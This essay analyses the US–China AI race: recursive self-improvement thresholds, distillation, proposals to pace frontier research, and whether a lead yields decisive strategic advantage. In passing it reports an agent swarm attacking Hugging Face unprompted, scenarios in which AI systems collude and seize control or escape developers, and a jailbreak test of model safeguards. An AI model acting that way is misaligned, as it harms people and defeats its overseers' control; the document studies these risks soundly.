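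If a better AI researcher can learn from one experiment what a weaker one needs ten to find out, a leader with a better private model could outpace a rival with just as many chips. If every idea needs a large test run however good the researcher is, progress depends mostly on chips and the private model helps less. A bottleneck on experiments would therefore help a rich American follower with plenty of chips but hurt a Chinese follower with fewer.

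### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

With staff and chips held fixed, the condition for a software intelligence explosion in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues is

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much software efficiency responds to research effort, e is how much research effort responds to AI capability, and c is how much capability responds to software efficiency. The researchers take r to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take c to be 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition then holds if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

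Cunningham and colleagues estimate e at 9 per cent, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. If a developer doubles its software efficiency, its model gains 4.5 points and makes its research about 1.5 times as productive. But the next improvements are harder to find, and keeping up the old pace would take twice the research effort, so progress slows without more people or chips. They describe the calculation as rough, and they see ample evidence that e has been rising.

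The same equations can show what happens to the gap between two developers that share nothing. Suppose the leader always has q times as many staff and research chips as the follower, while both train their models with the same amount of compute. Write s for 6.5e, the strength of the feedback when r is 1. Research effort is then proportional to these inputs multiplied by efficiency to the power s. If the two eventually improve at the same rate, the ratio of their efficiencies settles at

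q^(1/(1 − s))

| Research productivity gained per index point | Strength of feedback, s | Eventual efficiency ratio if q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| 5 per cent | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| 9 per cent | 0.59 | 5.3 |
| 12 per cent | 0.78 | 23 |
| 15.4 per cent or more | 1 or more | No limit |

Automated research could therefore widen the gap greatly without becoming self-sustaining. At the estimated 9 per cent, a twofold advantage in staff and chips would eventually become a fivefold advantage in software. At 12 per cent, still below the threshold, it would become 23-fold. The gap would take time to grow this large, and copying would limit it as long as followers could learn from the leader's recent models.

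Revenue could strengthen the feedback, because better models earn more money, which pays for chips and data for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop using a framework by Tom Davidson of Forethought and his co-authors, in which the separate feedbacks add up and can together pass the threshold even if software alone does not.

This loop also favours whoever sells the most. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The loop runs more slowly than the software loop because a company has to wait for its new chips. A leader weakens the loop if it stops selling its best model.

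The feedback may weaken. AI is likely to be most useful for improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making the code that runs a model's calculations use more of a chip's capacity. Code that already uses half of that capacity can at most double in speed. A leader might advance quickly on such work and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Followers would then have time to reach the same limit. Shortages of data, human judgement or chips for experiments could also end an acceleration.

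It is unclear how likely that is. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for each of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's later study of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

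Followers may not notice if a leader crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, similar to the reproduction number that shows whether an epidemic will grow. A developer can cross the threshold before its progress visibly speeds up, and can also progress very fast while staying below it. A doubled pace at Anthropic could therefore mean either a lead that keeps compounding or one that levels off. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much each new model speeds up work on the next, which is close to what Anthropic removed from METR's report.

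## If the leaders slow down, do the followers overtake them?

Followers would overtake the leaders only if their own research moved faster than the leaders' slowed research. A follower that depends on copying would get closer for a while and then slow down too, because the models it learned from would be improving more slowly. A slowdown would therefore show how fast followers can go without copying, which can't be inferred from the measured lag.

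This question became practical in 2026, when employees and executives of the leading companies called for "pacing" AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power it uses, while continuing to deploy AI.

### Homegrown and American-derived capability

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 1 December 2026) argues that anyone planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. Today's gap doesn't show this, because a follower that copies everything with a six-month delay would get the same benchmark scores today as one that started six months late and does its own research as fast as the leader.

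They divide Chinese models' capabilities into homegrown and American-derived. The homegrown capabilities come from China's own chips, talent and data. The American-derived ones come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research assistants.

Of the sources of Chinese progress that derive from American work, tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention, because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively fixable. There is good evidence that it is fixable, since Anthropic and OpenAI sharply reduced the leakage of reasoning traces within months by changing their own products. Stopping smuggling, by contrast, requires governments to act, and returning engineers keep their knowledge of training methods. How much distillation matters is less certain, because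 estimates of its share of Chinese progress vary widely.

Only some of the capability that China derives from America would weaken if American research slowed. Smuggled chips and environments that Chinese laboratories had already bought would work just as well. Distillation, research help and the theft of new methods would become less valuable, because they depend on what American companies have most recently achieved. An estimate of how fast China would go on its own should therefore include the smuggled chips.

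Cutting off distillation could also make the followers more self-reliant. Qi writes that American companies are now forcing them to rely more on their own models, chips, data and original training methods. This may slow them at first, but if they succeed, they will be better able to overtake a leader that slows down later.

### A year at half speed

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and then works at half speed for a year. The table measures progress in months of work at the leader's old speed, counting from the leader's level when the slowdown begins. The dependent follower always has what the leader had six months earlier. The independent follower does its own research at the leader's old speed.

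| | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at half speed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dependent follower | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Independent follower | −6 | 0 | 6 |

For the first six months, the two followers make identical progress because the dependent one is still copying what the leader achieved at full speed. The dependent follower then slows down and ends the year three months' worth of progress behind the leader. If the leader then returns to full speed, the gap grows back to six months' worth of progress over the next six months. The independent follower catches up with the leader at the end of the year and will overtake it if the leader stays at half speed.

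For the first six months of a slowdown, a government therefore could not tell from benchmarks which kind of follower it faced. By then the gap would have halved in either case, and officials might abandon the slowdown even if continuing it would not lose them the lead.

Real followers both copy the leader and make progress on their own. Gan's follower, which gets 80 per cent of its progress from copying, would also end the year about three months of progress behind. A follower that could move at half the leader's old speed without copying would be about two months behind. If the leader stayed at half speed, this follower would keep getting closer but would not overtake it.

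The main reason to think Chinese developers would be slower without copying is that they have less computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The Chinese laboratory would then work at just over half the American one's speed, so if the American laboratory slowed to half speed, the Chinese one would gain on it only very slowly without copying. The American laboratory's better models would raise the 1.9 figure, and its harder problems would lower it.

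### What the proposals would do with a lead

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not call for an immediate slowdown. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they want the means to slow down together. They do not specify how large a lead must be, and a joint slowdown would not require a lead if everyone complied.

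Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
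2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei would spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time without giving up America's lead.

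In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes clear that he would not give up the lead for a pause. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also wants America to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

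His company treats distillation as a threat to the lead that this plan relies on. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic urged tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. In its earlier policy paper on 2028, Anthropic said America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the company thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set norms for AI and would increase leverage in safety talks with Chinese experts.

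The AI Futures Project proposes that the leaders give up their lead. In Plan A, the scenario that Larsen, Dean and colleagues describe in *AI 2040*, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. If China refused a deal, American companies could still slow down together under "Domestic-first Plan A", which tilmanr and Schaeffer support. This version requires a lead over Chinese developers, because they would not be bound by it. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at six months.

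### How much time a lead can buy

If a follower progresses independently and as fast as the leader did before slowing down, the leader loses a month of its lead for each month of delay. A leader six months ahead could therefore delay a dangerous capability by up to six months without falling behind, either by working at half speed for a year or by stopping for six months.

The lag Raschka measured in December would give the leader about three months, or more if it has better unreleased models. But Amodei's extra year or two would require a lead of one to two years, as large as the one Anthropic hopes America could build with tighter controls. The present lead is too short to give the leader that much time against a fully independent follower.

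A follower whose progress depends on the leader's imposes no such limit. The leader could work at half speed for four years, gain two years of delay and still be ahead. These plans therefore depend heavily on how much of the follower's capability is homegrown and how much is derived from American models. A leader that wants to slow down also has a strong reason to prevent theft first, because a follower that steals the newest model catches up at once, however dependent it was before.

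A leader could also use up some of its advantage in chips by moving computing power away from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent, and then uses 51 per cent to serve customers. If Parrack's estimate of how research speed depends on computing power is right, this would reduce the company's pace by almost half. With 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's computing power, the company would still have slightly more for capabilities research, even if the counterpart used 66 per cent of its own for it.

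Parrack therefore thinks America can slow down without losing its advantage. Its research lead is a few months, but it has about nine times as much computing power as China, a gap that would take China years to close. Even if Chinese models became equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies for economic and military work. American laboratories could also use twice as much computing power for research as their Chinese rivals, extend their lead, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

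Serving more customers would give followers more opportunities to collect outputs, so this kind of pacing would depend on good defences against distillation. A long slowdown in AI research would also give China's chipmakers time to catch up, because it would not slow their factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which includes working hard to match American chip production.

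### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that if America slowed down, it would lose its lead and might never get it back. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who contrasts AI with the Cold War missile race. A country that was behind in missiles could build more, but if each generation of AI builds the next, a country with weaker AI might never catch up.

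So far, Chinese companies have mostly stayed within months of American ones despite having weaker models. Brose could still be right about the future if automated research becomes self-sustaining and the new leader keeps its models private. But China would first have to pass America, which it could do only by advancing quickly without relying on American models. Thiessen's argument is therefore strongest against a long slowdown by America alone, after China no longer needs American models.

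Going at full speed can also cause delays. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might not slow a lab much overall. This is hard to check, because nobody knows how many of those problems OpenAI would have had if it had moved more slowly.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. A lead could be in one capability or many, and last for weeks or years. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If he is right, losing a small lead for a few months would be much less dangerous than Thiessen suggests.

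Followers could also catch up through theft, whether or not the leaders slow down. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, cites a July break-in at OpenAI, in which the security start-up Hacktron took over two employee accounts. If hackers working for a state stole an AI system that could do research better than people, America would have no lead left to use for safety work. Harjas concludes that the laboratories should not push the frontier until they are secure against such attacks. Parrack likewise says that one benefit of pacing is more time to improve security. Both arguments depend on the companies using the time to improve security, and Parrack says they are not currently on track to protect themselves against a state.

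### Is the lead too short to be useful?

Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), estimates that America leads China by six to nine months and has about seven times as much computing power. That lead would not be long enough for the year or two that Amodei wants if China could keep going at full speed on its own. But Amodei feared in September that a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If danger is that close, even a three-month delay would give developers much more time to prepare.

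A longer delay would need China's cooperation. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a one-sided slowdown does not work, and surveys ways to check a joint one. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record what all their chips do and let auditors check the records. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

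China also has to want the deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so America must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, under which China would slow down while America keeps the export controls that hold China back. Under Plan A, China would get the chance to catch up, but America would have to give up the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

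### Would the leading companies entrench themselves?

Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it promotes rules that would benefit itself, and Amodei acknowledges the accusation. Some features of the pacing proposals do suit the leaders. If every American company had to slow down equally, the companies in front would stay there. Amodei cites as an advantage of coordinated pacing that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. In Dean and Larsen's example, the leading companies would also devote more of their chips to paying customers.

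Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He has also committed the company to accepting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do. Evaluators can check whether a company is using a slowdown for safety work, but they cannot stop it from gaining market power in the meantime.

Whether followers catch up depends largely on how the limits are designed. A limit that applied only to companies at the frontier would let followers such as Meta and Amazon catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress would preserve the current ranking. Plan A does the most to prevent the leaders from entrenching their lead, because their research is published and competitors can use it.

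## Would a lasting lead leave one dominant power or several?

A lasting lead leaves one dominant power only if, before rivals catch up, the leader can turn it into an advantage they cannot resist. Faster research makes this more likely, and easy copying makes it less likely. The outcome also depends on factories, armies, nuclear weapons and sabotage, so a country could have the best AI for years without becoming dominant.

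### Takeoff speed and the usual lag

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for a single winner. Katja Grace summarises the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. Its holder could use it to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency able to solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

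On this argument, whether one power dominates or several do depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading projects. In past technology races, that gap was usually between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If takeoff lasted a week, a rival four months behind would not have started when the leader finished. If it lasted 20 years, a rival four years behind would go through most of it alongside the leader, and several others probably would too.

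The outcome of a takeoff lasting a year or two is harder to predict, because the projects would overlap in time but not be equally capable. Bostrom notes that if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Grace's summary includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks new technologies normally spread too widely for this to happen. He argues that a small group with better technology does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes up for the group's smaller size. The group also has good reason to sell the technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

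That would make the team's work worth about $10 trillion a year, which Christiano called a modest fraction of the world's output. The required jump in productivity has shrunk since 2014 because AI companies have grown. A company spending $100 billion a year would need to become only a hundred times as productive to reach the same figure. But Christiano also thought an economically dominant company was more likely to have its property confiscated than to conquer anyone, and a larger company is no safer from confiscation.

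### Do innovations spread too fast for anyone to pull away?

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue over whether one project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thinks the chance is small, while Yudkowsky thinks there are strong reasons to expect it.

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its best inventions to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knows is the team led by computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which used its own software to improve its work. In 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating any industry. Hanson's explanation is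 that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also argues that first movers have gained less from each successive great change in history. Early humans displaced their relatives almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking new land and half by neighbours copying them. The places that industrialised first gained a larger share of the world economy, but they needed trading partners, and others could copy them. He thinks the main reason for this trend is that information leaks more easily than it used to, partly because competitors share more standards.

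Distillation is a leak of this kind. A follower needs no spy inside the leader's laboratory, because the product itself supplies the training data.

Yudkowsky replied that AI projects were more like separate species, which cannot exchange genes. In 2008, each project wrote most of its own code, and improvements to one system were hard to transfer to another. He also emphasized what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people write software a little faster, but an AI that could redesign itself would not need people to make the next improvement.

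*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions with what happened over roughly the next 15 years. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would pass easily between projects. Nearly everyone now builds on neural networks, and mostly on the Transformer. He was also closer to the truth about the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky was right on other points, including his view that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was a poor route to AI.

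This record favours Hanson for the period before AI does most of the research, but it is weaker evidence about what comes afterwards. Many of the improvements that spread had been published, and leading companies have since become more secretive. METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that recursivity has begun to matter, although Anthropic's pace roughly doubled over a year, whereas Yudkowsky had weeks or hours in mind.

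### Could an ordinary lead be enough?

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage without any sudden jump in AI progress, an argument he restates in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Since industrialisation began, a 30-year technological lead would plausibly have been enough to dominate the world. The iron-hulled steamships of the 1860s, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. If AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but is 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

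The condition is

L × s ≥ Y

where L is the lag in years, s is how much faster progress has become and Y is the lead needed at the old speed. If Y is 30 years, a leader six months ahead needs progress to be 60 times as fast. A leader only three months ahead needs it to be 120 times as fast, while one that keeps followers 21 months behind needs a speed-up of about 17. Copying therefore raises the speed at which an ordinary lead becomes decisive, and withholding models lowers it.

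The value of Y is a guess about the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Y also measures technology in general, and AI was already advancing much faster than industry did in those centuries, so Forethought's estimates of how far an intelligence explosion might compress recent AI progress cannot be used for s.

Kokotajlo later retracted part of the argument, because a lead in clock time shrinks if most of the leader's ideas come from public discoveries. He still thinks a decisive advantage is possible if research is concentrated enough. He thinks it would probably be enough for one company to do 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

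He also expects spies and leaks to matter less than they did during the Industrial Revolution, when rivals had decades to steal from an entire economy. Distillation weakens this point, because a follower can collect a model's outputs automatically, whereas a spy can't recruit informants 100 times as fast just because research has sped up. MiniMax, for example, redirected much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. The point still holds for methods and weights, and for any model the leader keeps to itself.

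### Four combinations of copying and research gains

The outcome depends on both how fast followers can copy and how much research speeds up, and the copying model from earlier gives rough numbers for each combination. "Open" means that followers copy at the starting speed (δ = 1) and leaders keep each model private for three months. "Closed" means that copying is half as fast and models stay private for a year. With modest research gains, the leader's software triples in efficiency each year and the follower's own research runs at half that pace. With large gains, the leader improves four times as fast as it does with modest gains, and the follower's own research doubles in speed.

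| Copying | Research gains | True lag | Leader's efficiency ÷ follower's | Outcome suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Modest | 9 months | 2.3 | Several powers of similar strength |
| Open | Large | 12 months | 81 | Several powers if the leader waits, but it may have a chance to dominate first |
| Closed | Modest | 24 months | 9 | A clear leader, whose rivals can offset part of the gap with chips and industry |
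| Closed | Large | 30 months | 59,000 | One dominant power, unless rivals steal its model, deter it or sabotage it |

Preventing copying multiplies the gap by about four when research gains are modest and by more than 700 when they are large. Leaders therefore have the most to gain from secrecy when AI does much of the research.

The table shows where each case would settle after many years, and a takeoff might be over before then. In a short takeoff, the speed of research would matter more than secrecy. If the leader sped up today, starting from the first row, after one year it would be about 21 times as efficient as the follower if copying stayed open, and about 58 times if copying were closed off.

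Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considers what happens if developers publish their methods and code. Everyone would then have similar algorithms and differ mostly in computing power and data. More developers would be near the frontier, and power after takeoff would more closely follow wealth and power before it. Distillation has only part of this effect, because it spreads a model's abilities but not the methods behind them.

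Bostrom also describes a case in which openness helps a small group win. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, anyone who has that idea can combine it with openly shared knowledge and pull ahead. The enormous spending on chips since he wrote makes this less likely, but a very efficient new training method could still let a small group win.

A leader might also become dominant without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies that compete on how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Each country learns to improve its AI by using it more widely, and the extra income pays for more chips. If these effects are strong enough, even a modest early lead keeps growing until the follower can no longer compete. But the follower catches up if technology spreads quickly or investment is slow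 to adjust.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both results. The simulations don't show which is more likely in reality. The model assumes that AI works as intended and that it can replace human labour perfectly, which probably makes the economic feedback too strong. Even so, the results mean that the "closed, modest" case might not stay as mild as the table suggests. Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. A companion article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that a follower can match the best models and still fall behind economically. In that case, Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag at release would be little evidence of whether China's economy was keeping up.

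### What the companies and forecasters expect

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that China's access to chips would decide whether the world became bipolar or unipolar, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. If China had AI as good as America's, he argued, it could devote more of its talent and money to military uses, and its industrial base could help it take a commanding lead in everything.

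In December 2026, Chinese companies have models within months of the best public American ones but far fewer chips to run them on, so the situation fits neither of Amodei's worlds well.

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 describes a future in which America leads China in AI by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In that future, the lead would also reinforce itself outside the laboratory, because more countries would buy American AI and talented researchers would keep moving to where the best models are.

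Anthropic does not claim that a lasting lead would amount to a decisive strategic advantage. It rejects the word "race" because the word implies a finish line, and describes a continuing contest in which the leader can set rules, deter aggression and bargain from strength. A leader could do all of that without being able to dominate China.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a much shorter lead. Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's model early in 2027, which brings China's main AI project within months of the leader. America has more chips and begins to pull ahead again, but its officials think the lead is too short for a pause.

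In one of the story's two endings, the American company keeps racing, and its AI system makes a deal with a Chinese one and takes control from people. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safe, but a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power. Theft keeps a second country in the race, but neither ending leaves two governments in a stable balance. A scenario can't show that events would go this way, but this one illustrates how a short lag could produce a dangerous race that still ends with a single winner.

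### From better models to power over rivals

Bauschard points out that different countries could lead in different uses of AI. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one country can do to another. If China could launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that America could neither stop nor recover from, China would have a serious advantage regardless of benchmark scores.

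Bauschard argues that manufacturing and energy matter as well as models. This has some support from Amodei, who feared that China's industrial base would upset the balance in a bipolar world. But if industry can decide the contest when models are equal, it can also make up for slightly worse models.

Anthropic accepts this too in its paper, saying that China could make up for worse models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world. But it still ranks model capability first, for two reasons. A government could start using some new abilities within weeks, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms. Better models would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could spread to other technologies.

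These arguments apply to different kinds of weapon. Suppose a leader's new model can design a weapon that takes M months to build in useful numbers. The follower gets an equally good model L months later and needs F months to build the same weapon. The leader then has the weapon to itself for

L + F − M

months. If the lag is six months and both countries need two years to build the weapon, the leader has it alone for six months. If the follower can build it in 18 months, the advantage disappears, and if the follower is faster still, it has the weapon first. China's manufacturing strength could cancel a short lead in this way. It would not help against a cyberattack tool, which takes almost no time to build, so the leader would have it alone for the whole lag.

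A two-year lead would be harder to cancel, and a very capable AI might also help the leader build factories faster. But the leader would still have to find materials, workers and energy, and better software speeds up those steps least.

An AI system or a company might not need its own army if it could work through other people. In a comment on Grace's summary, Kokotajlo compares this with the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions with the help of local rebels. He imagines an AI advising one side in a war between human factions and ending up in charge. Another commenter notes that European diseases also did much of the damage, so the conquests don't show what superior technology and clever alliances can achieve by themselves.

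### Nuclear deterrence

A weaker country with nuclear weapons can still deter a stronger one from trying to dominate it. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the dominant side might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. America would not dominate China if China could still destroy American cities in retaliation.

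Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But the United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not dominate the Soviet Union. The United States had few bombs at first and may have been unwilling to start another war, and the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a superintelligent AI would have many more uses than a bomb, but it shows that a country can have a revolutionary weapon to itself for years without gaining control of its main rival.

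According to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, deterrence would fail only if a state could disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. AI-assisted research might make this possible by helping the state find submarines and mobile missile launchers, make missiles accurate enough to destroy them with fewer civilian deaths, and intercept the missiles that survived.

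All three depend on equipment, and the first might require large numbers of satellites. Rivals would probably see much of this equipment being built, and they could respond by hiding their launchers better or building more missiles. A software lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence by itself. That would be much less certain with a lead of several years or a very large speed-up in military research.

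### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals might also act before the leader's advantage is complete. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would try to stop another from dominating it with AI. It could secretly sabotage the other's training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. If each state knows that the others can do this, none has much reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

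For this to work, states have to know roughly how close their rivals are. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't detect that a private model has doubled the speed of research inside one. Even METR could publish only part of what it learned at Anthropic. A state may act too late if it underestimates its rival, or start a needless war if it overestimates it. The leader could also make sabotage harder by spreading its work over many sites.

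Bauschard worries that a lead would provoke an attack. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. An overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Anthropic expects the same kind of lead to deter aggression. Both could be right at different times, because a growing lead gives the follower a reason to act before it is too late, while one that is already overwhelming may deter it.

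Copying may therefore make sabotage less tempting. A government that expects its companies to stay six months behind has less to fear from waiting than one whose companies have lost access to the leader's models and are falling further back. Leaders have good reasons to stop unauthorised distillation, but succeeding during a takeoff may make their rivals more desperate.

### Who would be dominant?

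A single dominant power could be a company, a state, an alliance or an AI system. Evidence that one of these would become dominant is often weak evidence that another would.

Becoming the one dominant power would be hardest for a company. It would have to outpace rivals in its own country, and the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close in capability. It would also have to avoid control by its own government, which can seize its property or restrict its products, as the American government did to Anthropic in June 2026. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, but not that a smaller body such as a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company might use its AI to gain control of the government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dishonest methods.

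A state has an army and can tax its economy and order its companies to cooperate. Grace's summary distinguishes the people who work on an AI project from those who control it, and notes that governments that expect an intelligence explosion may want to take control. They could do so by merging their country's leading projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A merger would also leave the leader with no domestic competitors, whatever happened abroad.

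When Amodei and Anthropic write of a lead for democracies, they usually mean a lead held by an alliance. America depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands for chips and the machines that make them, so it can't easily maintain its lead alone. This dependence gives its allies some influence over how it uses the lead. But they would have less if America's AI became good enough to replace what they supply, and an alliance that dominated the world could end up with one dominant member.

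An AI system could also become dominant if its developers lost control of it and its goals differed from theirs. *The Polarity Problem* applies Bostrom's reasoning to this case. If the first power-seeking AI gains strength quickly relative to the time before a second appears, it can prevent the second from becoming a threat. The outcome then depends on the lag between AI systems that have escaped control, which may have little to do with the lag between companies. A company that copied a rival's model within weeks might only create a second system with the same goals.

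Even an extremely capable AI doesn't have to be a single power, because different people may control different copies of it, as Grace points out. If a company sold its model to thousands of organisations, the model could do most of the world's work without making anyone dominant, as long as each copy served its own user. The company would gain power over its customers only if it could secretly control the copies or cut off the service.

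### The dangers of one power and of several

The main danger of a single dominant power is that nobody could stop it from abusing its position. Anthropic observes that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this need. Anthropic's paper is about the Chinese Communist Party, but the argument applies to any government or company. An obedient AI system would carry out orders that soldiers and officials might refuse. A single dominant power's mistakes would also be hard to correct, because no rival could demonstrate a better way or offer people somewhere else to go.

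Bostrom's paper on openness distinguishes between a small group capturing the future and the world having a single decision-making agency. Someone who fears the first could still want the second, if the agency answered to everyone. He thinks a world of many independent powers might be unable to handle some technologies. Suppose it became cheap to make an organism that could devastate the natural environment but very expensive to defend against it. With enough independent powers, one would eventually release it by accident, as blackmail or in a war.

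Copying makes this problem worse because it gives more people access to dangerous abilities. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and some models have weak safeguards to begin with. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the American government ran the test. GLM-5.3 has since given everyone access to an ability that one company had considered too dangerous to release only months earlier.

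Close competition also makes it harder to be careful, because a short lead leaves little time for safety work. Bostrom adds that a leader with rivals close behind may lose its lead if it uses safeguards that make its AI much slower. With many competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without such safeguards.

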